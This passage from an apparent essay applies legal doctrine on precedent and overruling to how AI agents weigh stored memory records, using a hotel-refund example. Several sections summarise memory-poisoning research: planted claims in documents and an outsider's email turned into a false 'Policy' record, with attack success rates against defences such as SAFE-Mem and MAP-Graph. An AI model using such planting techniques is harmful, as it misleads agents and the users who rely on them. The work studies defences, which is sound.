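| Requests to remember something that it later honoured | 71.5–79.5% | 2.0–9.6% | 83.1–86.3% |
| Mere suggestions about the user that it didn't repeat as fact | 35.1–45.8% | 94.7–98.7% | 48.4–51.4% |

TMA-NM blocked more planted claims than SAFE-Mem on three of the four models, but it lost nearly everything that users had asked the agent to remember, because most of it had arrived together with outside text. SAFE-Mem kept those requests and still blocked most of the planted claims. However, when a document merely suggested something about the user, the agent with SAFE-Mem asserted it as fact about half the time (last row), which is only modestly better than no defence and much worse than TMA-NM.

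The admission test accounts for most of the protection. With GPT-4o-mini, the memory let through 62.3% of planted claims without the test and 6.2% with it. However, the test lowered accuracy on questions about long, harmless conversations by 3.6 to 3.8 points on the two GPT models. It also depends on correctly judging whether a request needs more than a description. On that judgment, GPT-5.6-terra matched the researchers' own labels 94.0% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini matched them 85.3% of the time.

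One variant bears on Schauer's suspicion that a label won't stop people from relying on something they can see. Li and colleagues showed the model claims that had failed the test, marked as descriptions, instead of withholding them. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2.6% to 6.2% on GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% on GPT-4o-mini. The labels in AuthMem-Bench also worked less well on the weakest model tested. A label is better than nothing, but leaving a record out is safer when it has no proper use for the question at hand.

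Scope helped in a hospital-records task where several users shared a memory. One user's entries led the agent to draft code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of another user's questions, but the check on tool calls stopped all of that code from running. Without scope, 44.4% of the attacks ran. SAFE-Mem's scope limits whose affairs a source may settle but not which kinds of affairs, so it wouldn't distinguish the firm's finance manager from its safety officer if both spoke for the firm.

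### Graded uses and graded weight

SAFE-Mem's levels rank records by how much of the agent's behavior they cover, rather than by whether their authority is persuasive or binding. A rule from the firm therefore has a higher level than a preference from the firm, even though the firm is entitled to settle both matters. In legal terms, the levels divide binding force by subject, a little like a court that may decide procedure but not guilt.

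SAFE-Mem takes almost no account of how persuasive a record is. A judge can give a thorough foreign ruling more weight than a careless one, even though neither binds her. SAFE-Mem classes an engineer's ten-page report on the pool and a one-line complaint as descriptions at the same level, and leaves whichever model reads them to assess their credibility. Li and colleagues accept that the agent will still repeat a page's false statement to anyone who asks what the page said.

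The system also can't settle whether the manager's remark about pools in Record B was an instruction or an illustration. If the firm counts the manager as speaking for it, the remark has enough authority to be a rule. Whether it is treated as one then depends only on the kind that the extracting model assigns. The model has less information than the readers of *Ivey* had, and they disagreed on the same question.

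A second system separates permission from credibility. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, first remove every record that the agent isn't allowed to read. They rank the rest by

score = similarity × trust,

where trust is a number from 0 to 1 that falls if the record descends from an untrusted, private or revoked source. In the background example, Record E beat Record A on similarity, by 0.70 to 0.62. If E's origin in an outsider's email halved its trust and A kept full trust, E would score 0.35 and A would keep its 0.62.

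MAP-Graph also requires better evidence when more is at stake. The agent needs a trust value of at least 0.30 to answer a question, 0.60 for most other actions and 0.85 for high-risk ones. MAP-Graph uses the highest value among the supporting records, not their sum, so three copies of one summary count no more than the original. But three independent records also count no more than the strongest of them, even though their agreement would be additional evidence under Bayes' rule.

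MAP-Graph succeeded in 94.96% of 2,700 synthetic tasks but chose exactly the right response in only 72.70%, because blocking an action could count as success even when another response was correct. The tasks supplied each source's permissions and trustworthiness in advance, which a firm would have to work out for itself.

### From record D to record E

MAP-Graph keeps a link from every summary to the records behind it, and this link is what the refund agent lacks. Suppose the firm still has its old messages and somebody uses them to trace Record E. The history might run as follows:

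1. A host emails, "Refunds have a cap of 10%." The agent's mailbox tool returns the email, which the store keeps as Record D.
2. At the end of the session, a program asks a model for lasting facts in short declarative sentences. It writes "Refunds are capped at 10%", and the host disappears.
3. A later pass tidies the store. The sentence sounds like a rule, so the model puts "Policy:" in front of it. This is Record E.
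4. Another agent retrieves Record E, refuses a guest and saves the refusal as Record C, without reasons.

No step required a lie or an attack. The second step did the most damage, and the source-aware instructions from AuthMem-Bench target it. They would have produced something like "A host wrote that refunds are capped at 10%." If the program had missed it, a second model could still have matched the sentence to the email and labelled it Unendorsed, as long as the email was still stored.

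Under SAFE-Mem, the third and fourth steps would have been harmless. In the third, the word "Policy" may change a claim's kind from description to rule, but the claim's authority still comes from the email and stays at the level of a description. In the fourth, the system stores the agent's answer at the lowest authority of anything the agent had in view, so a refusal based on a description is stored as another description.

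The trace also shows how Record C relates to Record E. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, distinguishes what *influenced* an action from what *supports* it. A false memory can cause an action without supporting it. Record E influenced the refusal in this history, and a log of retrieved records would show that. Showing that the refusal had no support would take a further check on whether the host could set refund terms. None of the benchmarks listed in the survey tests the whole chain from source to action.

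The agent may need to trace the refund cap back further than the host, who may have invented it or may have been quoting her contract with the firm. If the contract does cap refunds, the limit is real, even though neither of the two records that led the agent to it had the authority to impose one. The agent should then store the clause itself, with a link to the contract, and stop relying on the summary.

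## When a record may be set aside, and why follow a mistaken one

If the host's contract contains no cap on refunds, the agent can set aside Record E, because nobody with the power to set a cap did so. Record A, the firm's own rule, is a harder case because the firm did issue it, but the agent may still come to think that its 72-hour deadline is too short.

Judges often have to follow decisions they think are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the common law didn't have to work this way. Sometimes the legal arguments on both sides are equally good, so a court can settle the law either way without making a mistake. A legal system could make only those decisions binding and let later courts ignore mistaken ones. The common law makes later courts follow mistakes too, though it gives some courts a limited power to overrule them.

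### Four reasons to follow a wrong decision

Consistency is a stronger reason to follow an earlier decision when either answer was acceptable than when the decision was mistaken. The argument for repeating even a mistake is that people in the same position should get the same treatment, and if it is too late to change the first decision, a court can treat the second person alike only by repeating it. But a mistake that hurt the first person is no reason to hurt the second, and a mistake in the first person's favour was just good luck. Innocent purchases of stolen goods are a case where either answer is acceptable. Some legal systems let the buyer keep the goods and others return them to the owner. Both people are innocent, so the law has to pick one rule and stick to it. Similarly, a firm could reasonably refund 20% or 30% for a closed pool, but once it has chosen 20%, the next guest with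 the same complaint should get 20% too.

Another argument for following past decisions is that people plan around them, and it seems unfair to upset their expectations. According to the encyclopedia, this argument is circular. An expectation deserves protection only if the institution already follows its past decisions, or has some other good reason to, so expectations can't justify the practice. For example, a company that orders stationery in January doesn't owe the supplier another order in June, even if the supplier expects one.

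The third argument is *replicability*. Judges make mistakes and disagree with each other, but if they follow earlier cases, a lawyer who knows those cases can estimate what the next judge will do, and her clients can plan accordingly. This works even when the earlier case was wrong, so according to the encyclopedia, it is a reason for courts to follow some mistakes. But predictability has to be weighed against the harm a bad rule does, so the argument may support only a weaker doctrine, in which lower courts could depart from clearly immoral decisions and higher courts could overrule themselves more freely.

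Finally, some writers argue that courts need the power to make law because legislation leaves gaps and contains errors. The reasons for following a decision that fills a gap are again equal treatment and predictability. Correcting an error requires a power to overrule, but that need doesn't give courts a reason to follow the error.

### Should an agent's own past bind it?

These arguments are about institutions, whereas a person is normally free to reconsider last year's choice. If an agent reading its own log is like a person reading her diary, Record C, the agent's unexplained denial, is at most a hint about the right answer. This is the most serious objection to applying precedent to agents. The objection assumes that there is a single decision-maker, that nobody has relied on the earlier choice, and that reconsidering it takes little effort.

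The first assumption often fails. A firm may run hundreds of copies of an agent at once, and the guests they serve can compare answers. The copies can disagree even when they run the same model. In the audit by Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek gave different answers to the same close call. Guests whose cases are close calls are then like litigants who draw different judges, and replicability matters to them. An assistant that works for one person is closer to the diary, since that person can change her mind whenever she likes.

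Reliance depends on who heard the answer. If an agent tells a guest in writing that guests get a refund when the pool is closed, and she stays on because of that answer, the firm should honour it, just as a person should keep a promise. A later guest who never heard the answer hasn't relied on it. Nobody could have relied on Record C, because it is in a private log.

Agents differ from courts most in how easily they can reconsider a decision. A court needs fresh arguments and perhaps an appeal, while an agent can reread a request in seconds. This creates a problem because guests can keep asking. If an agent approves a close call half the time, and each attempt is independent, a guest who asks four times has a 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94% chance of at least one approval, compared with 50% for a guest who accepts the first answer. The agent should therefore stick to its answer to the *same* guest unless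 she brings something new. Lawyers treat this as finality of judgments, which is separate from precedent.

Whether an agent's decisions should bind it in *later* guests' cases depends on the firm. A firm with many customers has good reason to treat decisions as binding when they come with reasons. If the firm doesn't treat them as binding, the agent's own decisions are only evidence.

### Who may overrule, and on what grounds

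From 1898 the House of Lords considered itself bound by its own decisions, so only Parliament could correct its mistakes. In the Practice Statement of 1966, the Lords announced that they would still normally follow their earlier decisions but would depart from one "when it appears right to do so". They explained that following precedent too rigidly could cause injustice and hold back the law's development. They also promised to bear in mind the contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements that people had based on the old law, and the special need for certainty in criminal law. The Statement did not change how lower courts were to use precedent.

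The Court of Appeal has much less freedom. In *Young v Bristol Aeroplane* (1944), it held that it must follow its own decisions, with three exceptions:

- If two of its decisions conflict, it may choose between them.
- It must refuse to follow a decision that can't stand with a ruling of the House of Lords, even if the Lords never expressly overruled it.
- It need not follow a decision that it made *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of a statute or a binding precedent.

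Disagreement with the earlier reasoning isn't on the list. The third exception also doesn't allow a lower court to disregard a higher court's decision. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) cites *Cassell v Broome*, which established that the Court of Appeal couldn't disregard a House of Lords decision even if the Lords had made it *per incuriam*.

The U.S. Supreme Court weighs several factors before it overrules one of its own decisions, as it did on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without the cause the statute required. She relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision about the same commission, which *Morrison v. Olson* had left standing. In 2025 a trial judge and an appeals panel had sided with her because the 1935 decision still bound them.

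Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter*, a law firm's summary, sets out how the majority applied the factors:

- **Reasoning.** The 1935 Court had called executive work "quasi-judicial" or "quasi-legislative" and had explained little beyond the label.
- **Consistency with other cases.** The Court had applied the decision only once, to a body that purely decided disputes, and had otherwise undermined it over the years.
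- **Workability.** Lower courts had found it confusing.
- **Reliance.** Slaughter argued that Congress had designed agencies around it, but the majority didn't accept this as a legitimate interest.

"If anything more is left of Humphrey's, the Court overrules it," Chief Justice Roberts wrote, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The vote was 6–3. *A President Unbound*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that the majority gave precedent little weight, if any. The factors leave room for that complaint because only reliance measures what people would lose from a change, while the others measure how weak or isolated the old case is. A court that discounts reliance comes close to overruling a case just because it was wrong.

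### Precedents that clash

Di Florio and her co-authors drop the assumption in Horty's basic model that past decisions never contradict each other, and they add dates and a hierarchy of courts. Let H be the set of pairs in which the first court ranks above the second, B the set of pairs in which the first court's decisions bind the second, and I the set that pairs each court with itself. In a common-law system,

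H ⊆ B ⊆ H ∪ I.

A higher court always binds a lower one, and the only other court that may bind a court is itself. To decide a new case, a court then does the following:

1. It collects the earlier decisions that cover the case. A decision covers it if every factor that favoured the winner is present again and the loser's side has no new factor.
2. It keeps those from courts whose decisions bind it.
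3. It removes any that a higher court, or the same court using a power to overrule itself, has since overruled.
4. It removes its own *per incuriam* decisions.
5. Among those left, it follows the latest decision of the highest court.

A decision is *per incuriam* if it went against the precedent the court should have followed at the time. That precedent may itself have been a *per incuriam* decision of the same court, in which case the court was free to ignore it. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to work back through the whole chain of cases.

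In the worked example from Di Florio and colleagues, p, q and r are factors for the claimant, and t and v are factors for the defendant.

| Decision, oldest first | Factors | Winner | Status when the new case arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supreme Court | p, t, v | Claimant | Overruled by 3 |
| 2. Court of Appeal | p, r, t, v | Claimant | Overruled by 3 |
| 3. Supreme Court, using its power to overrule itself | p, r, t, v | Defendant | In force, but doesn't cover the new case |
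| 4. Court of Appeal | p, t, v | Claimant | *Per incuriam*, because it went against 3 |
| 5. Court of Appeal | p, q, t | Defendant | In force |
| New case in the High Court | p, q, t, v | | |

Decision 3 doesn't cover the new case, because the claimant now has an extra factor, q. Decisions 1, 4 and 5 do, but the Supreme Court has overruled 1. The High Court can't ignore 4, despite its flaw, because a higher court decided it. Decisions 4 and 5 conflict, and 5 prevails because it is later, so the defendant wins.

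A court that looked only at rank would have followed decision 1, which is no longer law. Looking only at dates gives the right answer here by luck. If another High Court judge had decided a similar case for the claimant last week, following the newest decision would have been wrong.

Di Florio and her co-authors prove that, if any binding precedents remain, the procedure gives a single answer as long as no two of the highest court's remaining decisions count as simultaneous. If two came out in the same week and disagree, it can return both outcomes. The procedure favors the later decision, which is only one convention. The Fifth Circuit, a U.S. court of appeals, follows the earlier of two conflicting panel decisions, and *Young* lets the Court of Appeal choose. In the model, ignorance of a precedent is also inferred from the result, so a court that knowingly defied a precedent would get the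 same label as one that did not know of it.

### Where "newest wins" goes wrong

Many agent memories go straight to the date. When a model judges two records contradictory in FadeMem, Wei and colleagues multiply the older record's strength by

exp(−ρ × gap),

where the gap is the difference in age as a fraction of a set number of days, up to a maximum of 1, and ρ sets how strong the effect is. Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote either record.

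Dates help in choosing between versions of a record when every version comes from an equally good source. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested memories of 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and reported results for 468 of them. A search by meaning put an outdated version first 53.0% of the time. Re-sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time.

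The models that read those results didn't always benefit, because the old version was still in the context. Without dates in the text, the re-sorting lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 55.8% to 32.9% but raised GLM-4.6's from 61.1% to 67.7%. With the year shown beside each fact, both reached about 95%. Replacing the old version in the store gave about 98% accuracy even without dates, but it destroys the history, and the software can't undo the mistake if it wrongly treats two different facts as one.

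Records with validity dates avoid that loss, provided the software checks the dates. Graphiti, an open-source memory system, keeps replaced facts and marks them as no longer valid. In a smaller test, it correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts, but its default search didn't use the marks, so the current version came first only 34.7% of the time. When Murshed made the search give priority to valid facts, the figure rose to 83.3%. An agent could therefore keep following a rule even after its firm has recorded that the rule was withdrawn.

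In Murshed's main test, the newest statement is the true one by construction. A firm's store offers no such guarantee. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared "last write wins", in which the newest claim replaces the old one, with a score that averages three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = (recency + evidence + trust) / 3.

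The evidence score depends on the type of source, from 1.00 for verified user input down to 0.30 for an agent's bare claim and 0.10 for an unsigned one. Trust is the source's past accuracy in that subject, and starts at 0.5. If the scores of two claims differ by less than 0.05, the system keeps both. Otherwise it archives the lower-scoring one.

| | Last write wins | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|
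| Web questions: wrong overwrites, as a share of decided cases | 12.2% | 3.9% |
| Web questions: share of cases decided | 89.5% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic memories: wrong overwrites, as a share of decided cases | 23.3% | 12.7% |
| Synthetic memories: share of cases decided | 96.6% | 57.7% |

The averaged score made fewer bad replacements, partly because it left many more cases open. On the synthetic memories, the last-write-wins rule got 56.8% of all cases right, against 39.9% for the averaged score.

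An average can also let a new claim from a poor source outrank an old rule from a good one. Suppose an agent writes in a summary today that "Refunds above 500 euros need a manager", while the firm's 200-day-old rule sets the limit at 300. The rule has the top evidence score, the summary has the score of a bare claim, and both have a neutral trust score of 0.5. By default, the recency score halves every 24 hours.

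| | Recency | Evidence | Trust | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's rule | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The agent's new summary | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The summary scores 0.10 higher, so the system archives the firm's rule. Removing recency from the score would fix this case, but if the firm itself changed the limit to 500, its old and new rules would get identical scores, and the system would have no basis for following one over the other. Recency is useful for choosing between records of the same rank, so the agent should consider it only after comparing the records' sources.

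*Not All Memories Are Equal* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that works roughly this way. When two records conflict, it prefers a team's decision to one member's note, then a valid record to an outdated one, then the more recently updated record. In the main test, it scored 84.9% at keeping the team's current decisions in the top five results, compared with 49.1% for a baseline that kept only recent records and so lost team decisions that were old but still in force. GPT-5 generated the test projects from published biomedical papers, and the designers made the team's decisions authoritative from the start. The experiment therefore shows that a recency rule loses authoritative records, but it doesn't test whether teams are usually right.

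Checking rank before validity could let a withdrawn team decision that is still in the store override a member's accurate note. Shi and colleagues reduce this risk by having a model rewrite outdated records earlier. Courts remove overruled decisions before they compare ranks, which is safer.

Sometimes neither source nor date shows which of two conflicting records to trust. *MoM* (2026) tested a case in which two reports put the same object in different places and a later check established where it was. A memory system that kept both reports and then recorded the resolution answered correctly 97.9% of the time after the check. An ordinary system that stored raw text detected the conflict in 96.4% of cases but answered correctly only 57.1% of the time after the check.

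### Records that nobody withdrew

A record can also go out of date without anyone saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that she enjoys cycling to work every day. Months later, she mentions that she broke her leg playing basketball. She never says she has stopped cycling, but an assistant that still plans her commute by bike has failed to infer that from her injury.

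Their benchmark has 400 such scenarios, with three questions about each. One is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds. Another assumes the old fact, as in a request for a bike maintenance plan. The last is a request for help, such as a commuting plan, where a good answer depends on the new fact. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. Where the old and new statements were about the same thing, such as where the user lives, it recognised the change in 92% of direct questions but corrected the false assumption in only 30% of the questions that contained one. Where the change was indirect, as with the broken leg, the figures were 69% and 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February 2026, and newer models may do better.

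Retrieving the newer statement wasn't enough. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems in the test, retrieved it for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, and still failed 99.0% of those. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that reviews older records when new information arrives. For each record that might be affected, a model decides whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) similarly recommends that a memory system mark old records as active, replaced, contradicted or kept only as history.

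The scenarios in *STALE* are about a user's circumstances, and an agent should be more cautious about applying the same inference to rules. A broken leg can make "she cycles to work" false for now. But suppose the firm set the 72-hour deadline because its repair crew came twice a week, and the crew now comes daily. The deadline may have lost its purpose, but it is still the rule until the firm changes it, and an agent that marked it as stale would be overruling the firm.

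### TRACE: separate tests for source and validity

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that leaves a shared project and later returns. In one example, the agent saves a travel plan before leaving. While it is away, its teammates change the hotel, the railway reschedules the train, and nobody settles the pickup time. The plan was accurate when the agent saved it, so checking its source would reveal nothing wrong.

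TRACE decides what the agent may use when it comes back:

1. At departure, the system saves the part of the shared project that the agent could see, with references to the sources.
2. On return, it adds the changes made in the meantime.
3. It removes records that a later change expressly revoked or replaced, or that have expired. A model then looks for changes that might undermine a record indirectly, and a second check confirms or rejects each one.
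4. Each remaining record must pass four tests: authorisation, time, applicability and provenance.
5. The system selects a limited set of records that covers the agent's unfinished duties. If it can't cover them, it blocks the return or starts the agent afresh.

Writing A, T, U and P for the four tests, the eligible records m in the pool are

E = {m : A(m) ∧ T(m) ∧ U(m) ∧ P(m)}.

A record has to pass all four tests, so being new can't make up for a missing authorisation, as it could if the results were averaged. The provenance test checks whether the record has references to its source, and the time test checks whether it is still in force, so a record can pass either one and fail the other. A statement that passes the provenance test can still be false. The authorisation test covers only what the returning agent may use, given its role and whom it acts for, so the refund firm would need a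 further test of whether a record's author had the authority to make the rule.

In one experiment, the saved records were still valid in half the cases and outdated in the rest. The results below are for an agent running on Qwen3.5.

| | Valid information available | Invalid information rejected | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore everything saved | 50.0% | 50.0% | 95.1% |
| Start with an empty memory | 0.0% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
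| TRACE | 96.0% | 98.8% | 94.3% |

The agent with an empty memory gave the most correct answers, so accuracy alone would not have shown that it had lost everything useful. TRACE kept nearly all the valid information and rejected nearly all the rest, but its accuracy was about two points lower.

On the indirect conflicts from *STALE*, TRACE was more accurate than all five other methods in the main comparison. It beat the best of them by 27.5 points when the agent ran on DeepSeek, 22.3 on Qwen and 18.5 on Gemini, but used about 2.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the other methods. In a smaller comparison, CUPMem was more accurate than TRACE, at 80.6% against 58.9%, but used four times as many tokens. Without the check for indirect changes, TRACE's accuracy with Qwen fell by 25.8 points. TRACE brought no consistent gain on a third benchmark, where updates stated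 plainly what they replaced, so a firm whose rules always name the rules they replace may not need it. TRACE's accuracy also fell with longer absences, from 73.3% after the shortest to 43.3% after the longest.

### The agent's denial and the firm's rule

The refund agent may decide the pool request without following Record C. The denial in that record never bound the agent, so the agent doesn't need the power to overrule it. Nobody relied on the denial, and because it came with no reasons, following it wouldn't help anyone predict the next decision.

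The agent shouldn't delete the record, though. If the new guest gets a refund, the earlier one may have a fair complaint. The argument from consistency depended on it being too late to change the first decision, but a firm can usually still pay the earlier guest. The agent should mark the denial as not to be followed and ask a person to review it. It can't correct the denial itself, because it doesn't know why the earlier guest was refused.

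The agent should treat Record A differently. Suppose a guest reports broken heating after 80 hours, and the agent has good evidence that the 72-hour deadline drives away more business than it saves. The agent should still apply the deadline and report the problem with it. A well-known model for American judges is a 1996 opinion by Judge Richard Posner, of a federal court of appeals, applying *Albrecht*, a 1968 Supreme Court decision that barred suppliers from setting maximum resale prices. He wrote that *Albrecht* had "wobbly, moth-eaten foundations" and explained why, but followed it. The next year, in *State Oil v. Khan*, the Supreme Court overruled *Albrecht* but said Posner's court had been right to apply it, because only the Supreme Court could overrule its own precedents.

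A useful report from the agent would name the rule, describe the guest's case and give the evidence for a longer deadline. The agent can store the report as its own opinion but not as a new rule, because the next copy might read a new rule as permission to ignore the deadline. The agent should also tell the guest how to ask for a person to reconsider her case. If the firm agrees with the agent, it can pay her later, so following a mistaken deadline usually means she is paid late. If every copy of the agent dropped the rules it disagreed with, the firm could no longer tell guests which rules applied.

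The agent doesn't have to apply Record A if the firm has withdrawn it. If a newer rule from the firm contradicts it, the newer rule prevails because both have the same source. If consumer law seems to require a refund despite the deadline, the situation resembles the second exception in *Young*, which covers a decision that can't stand with a higher authority. An agent may easily misread a statute, so it should pass the request to a person before refusing.

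If the firm extends the deadline to 96 hours, it should say when the change takes effect. A court that overrules a precedent normally changes the law for past events too, while new legislation usually applies only from its start date. Without a date, the agent can't tell whether the guest who reported after 80 hours now qualifies.

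## A procedure for weighing retrieved records

An agent can combine the checks on a record's force, source, content and fit into one procedure. It should run the procedure once for each question a request raises, because a record that settles one question may have no proper use in answering another. The pool request raises four questions: whether the guest reported the fault in time, whether a closed pool qualifies for a refund, how much the firm should pay, and who may approve the payment.

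For each question, the agent takes every retrieved record through these steps:

1. **Is the record still in force?** Look for a withdrawal, a replacement or an expiry date. Use a record that is no longer in force only for questions about the past.
2. **Could its source settle this question for this principal?** The author must have had the power to decide this subject on behalf of the person or firm the agent acts for.
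3. **Which part of it decided something?** Find the rule, or the ruling and the reason for it. Set remarks and illustrations apart, unless the author meant them as instructions and had the power to give them.
4. **Does the new case match in the respects that mattered?** Compare the facts that the rule names or that the earlier decision relied on.
5. **If all four answers are yes, follow the record or distinguish it.** To distinguish it, name a difference that its author didn't weigh and that justifies another result. If two such records conflict, prefer the author who ranks higher on this subject, and between equals prefer the later record.
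6. **Otherwise, weigh it as evidence.** Ask how reliable the source is, how good its reasons are, and whether the record is independent of the others. If it makes no answer more likely, keep it as context only.
7. **Decide or ask.** If no record settles the question, decide from the evidence, provided the principal has given the agent that power. If not, ask someone who has it.
8. **Store the decision.** Record who decided, for what reasons, which cases the decision is meant to cover, and which records it relied on.

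An agent may distinguish only past decisions, so it may not make an exception to the 72-hour deadline in Record A. That deadline is a rule in fixed words, and an exception would change the firm's rule.

An agent often won't know the answer to one of the four opening questions, and it shouldn't treat "unknown" as "no". For example, a record with no named author may still be the firm's own rule. The agent can't treat it as binding yet, but if a mistake would be serious, it should look for the record's source or choose a response that is acceptable whether or not the record is binding.

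A single record has to pass all four questions, so their order doesn't change the result. Checking dates and authors first saves work, because ordinary code can do it from stored fields, while a model has to read the text to find a ruling or compare two cases. It also keeps withdrawn text away from the model, which matters because in *MemSyco-Bench* an outdated preference could still influence an answer after the agent had recognised the newer one.

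### Where the steps come from

The procedure as a whole is new, and no test has shown that it works. Agent systems already use versions of some of its parts, but the others come only from law.

| Step | Tested in an agent system? | Legal or theoretical basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In force | Yes, in TRACE | Courts' treatment of overruled decisions |
| 2. Source | Yes, in SAFE-Mem | Jurisdiction, which gives each subject its own ranking |
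| 3. Deciding part | No | The tests for a holding |
| 4. Match | Partly, in Chen and Zhang's selection of precedents | Horty's model of reasons |
| 5. Follow or distinguish | Partly, in Shi and colleagues' order for conflicts | Common-law practice |
| 6. Evidence | Partly, in MAP-Graph's trust scores | The *Skidmore* factors and Bayes' rule |
| 7. Decide or ask | Partly, in MAP-Graph's thresholds for risky actions | Limits on delegated power |
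| 8. Store | Partly, in MAP-Graph's links to sources | Written judgments |

Two other works cover several steps at once. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) turns the courts' tests of relevance, binding authority, time and overruling into a formal logic, intended as a basis for programs that check whether a system's predictions respect precedent. The logic does not define what makes a case relevant, so somebody still has to supply step 4. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes DiscernMem, a memory that stores each rule of behaviour with its scope and the conditions for using or avoiding it. A model proposes the rules and checks their scope, and code outside the model validates them.

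*What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) describes the closest tested counterpart to this procedure. A model reads a request and all the memories retrieved for it, then labels each memory, for example by type of statement, whom it concerns and whether it is current. Fixed code then assigns each memory a permitted use or leaves it out of the prompt. One version first splits a memory into parts. If a user prefers brand A because its battery lasts longest, the preference and the claim about the battery get separate labels, much as step 3 separates a ruling from a remark.

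Liu and Ding tested this version on questions that have an objectively right answer but touch on a user's stored preference. The share of answers that adopted a misconception fell from 45.2%, when the agent saw every retrieved memory, to 20.4%. To check that the gain didn't come just from showing fewer memories, they compared three ways of choosing the same number of memories. The failure rate was 23.3% with the labels and code, 31.7% with a random choice, and 44.3% with the most relevant memories. Choosing by relevance did worse than choosing at random, probably because only memories related to the question can mislead the agent.

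The method had drawbacks. The agent failed to apply a preference it should have used in 20.0% of cases, up from 14.7%. When a memory contradicted evidence in the prompt, the agent still followed the memory 84.0% of the time, compared with 91.7% without the method and never when the memory system was off. The advantage over relevance ranking also didn't appear in Liu and Ding's development tests. In another test, of finer distinctions, the labelling model applied the ordinary-context label to 56% of the memories it should have restricted, and fixed code can't correct a wrong label.

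### The pool refund, step by step

Applying the whole procedure to the example requires a few more invented facts. The stay cost 1,250 euros, or 250 a night, and the listing promised a pool. In Record B, the manager refunded half the price of the two cold nights for two reasons: the listing had promised heating, and the house was too cold to sleep in. The firm treats managers' decisions as binding and lets the agent decide refunds of up to 300 euros on its own. Record E came from the host's email, Record C relied on Record E, and the host's contract contains no cap.

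| Record | In force? | Can its source settle refunds? | What it decided | Match with a closed pool? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the firm's rule | Yes | Yes | The deadline and the 300-euro limit | Yes, on those two points | Follow |
| B, the manager's decision | Yes | Yes | A refund for failed heating | No | Evidence |
| C, the agent's denial | Not withdrawn | No | Nothing beyond the result | Unknown | Context only |
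| D, the host's email | Not withdrawn | No | Nothing | Not reached | Barred for refund terms |
| E, the summary | Not withdrawn | No | Nothing | Not reached | Context only |

Record A settles two of the four questions. The guest reported the closure on day one, within the deadline, and 250 euros is below the limit, so the agent may approve the payment.

No record settles whether a closed pool qualifies. The manager's decision relied on both a broken promise and a freezing house, and a closed pool involves only the broken promise. Under Horty's model, a decision that rested on two reasons together doesn't bind a case that has only one of them. The manager's remark that a closed pool would get the same treatment is a dictum.

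Both are still evidence. Suppose a manager who would pay for a closed pool is six times as likely to make that remark as one who wouldn't. If the agent starts with even odds, the remark raises them to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. Records C and E don't lower that probability, because both rely on statements by a host who can't set refund terms.

Whether 86% is enough depends on what each mistake would cost. The agent should pay if

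p > P / (P + R),

where p is the probability that the refund is right, P is the cost of a wrong payment and R is the cost of a wrong refusal. If the firm considers a wrong payment three times as bad, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%, and the agent should still pay.

The agent can calculate the amount by the manager's method, since "the same treatment" naturally covers the sum too. Half the price of two nights is 250 euros, which is what the guest asked for, so the agent pays it.

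It then stores a record such as this: "The refund agent paid 250 euros for a pool that was closed for two of five nights. The guest reported the closure on day one. The listing promised a pool, and a manager's heating decision suggested the same treatment. No rule covers pools. This decision isn't a rule for later cases unless a manager adopts it." The record links to A and B. A later agent can use it as evidence, but can see from the links that it isn't independent of the manager's remark.

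An agent that ranks records by similarity and recency would probably decide differently. The table below scores each record by the average of the two, with recency falling by about 1% a day. The figures for A and E come from the earlier scoring example, and the rest are invented.

| Record | Similarity | Age in days | Recency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, the agent's denial | 0.80 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
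| E, the summary | 0.70 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D, the host's email | 0.66 | 12 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| B, the manager's decision | 0.74 | 90 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| A, the firm's rule | 0.62 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

If the software puts the top three records in the context, the agent sees a denial and two statements of a cap. It would probably refuse the guest or pay at most 125 euros, 10% of the price. All three records trace back to one host, and none comes from anyone at the firm. The denial alone could also sway the decision, as recorded outcomes did for some models in the audit by Yao and colleagues. If the records had different ages, the manager's decision could rank first, but only because it was recent.

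### A claim for 350 euros

Suppose the home costs 350 euros a night, so half the price of two nights is 350 euros. The evidence for the refund is as strong as before, but Record A now requires a manager's approval. The agent should send the manager the request with its reasons and a recommendation, and pay nothing until she answers.

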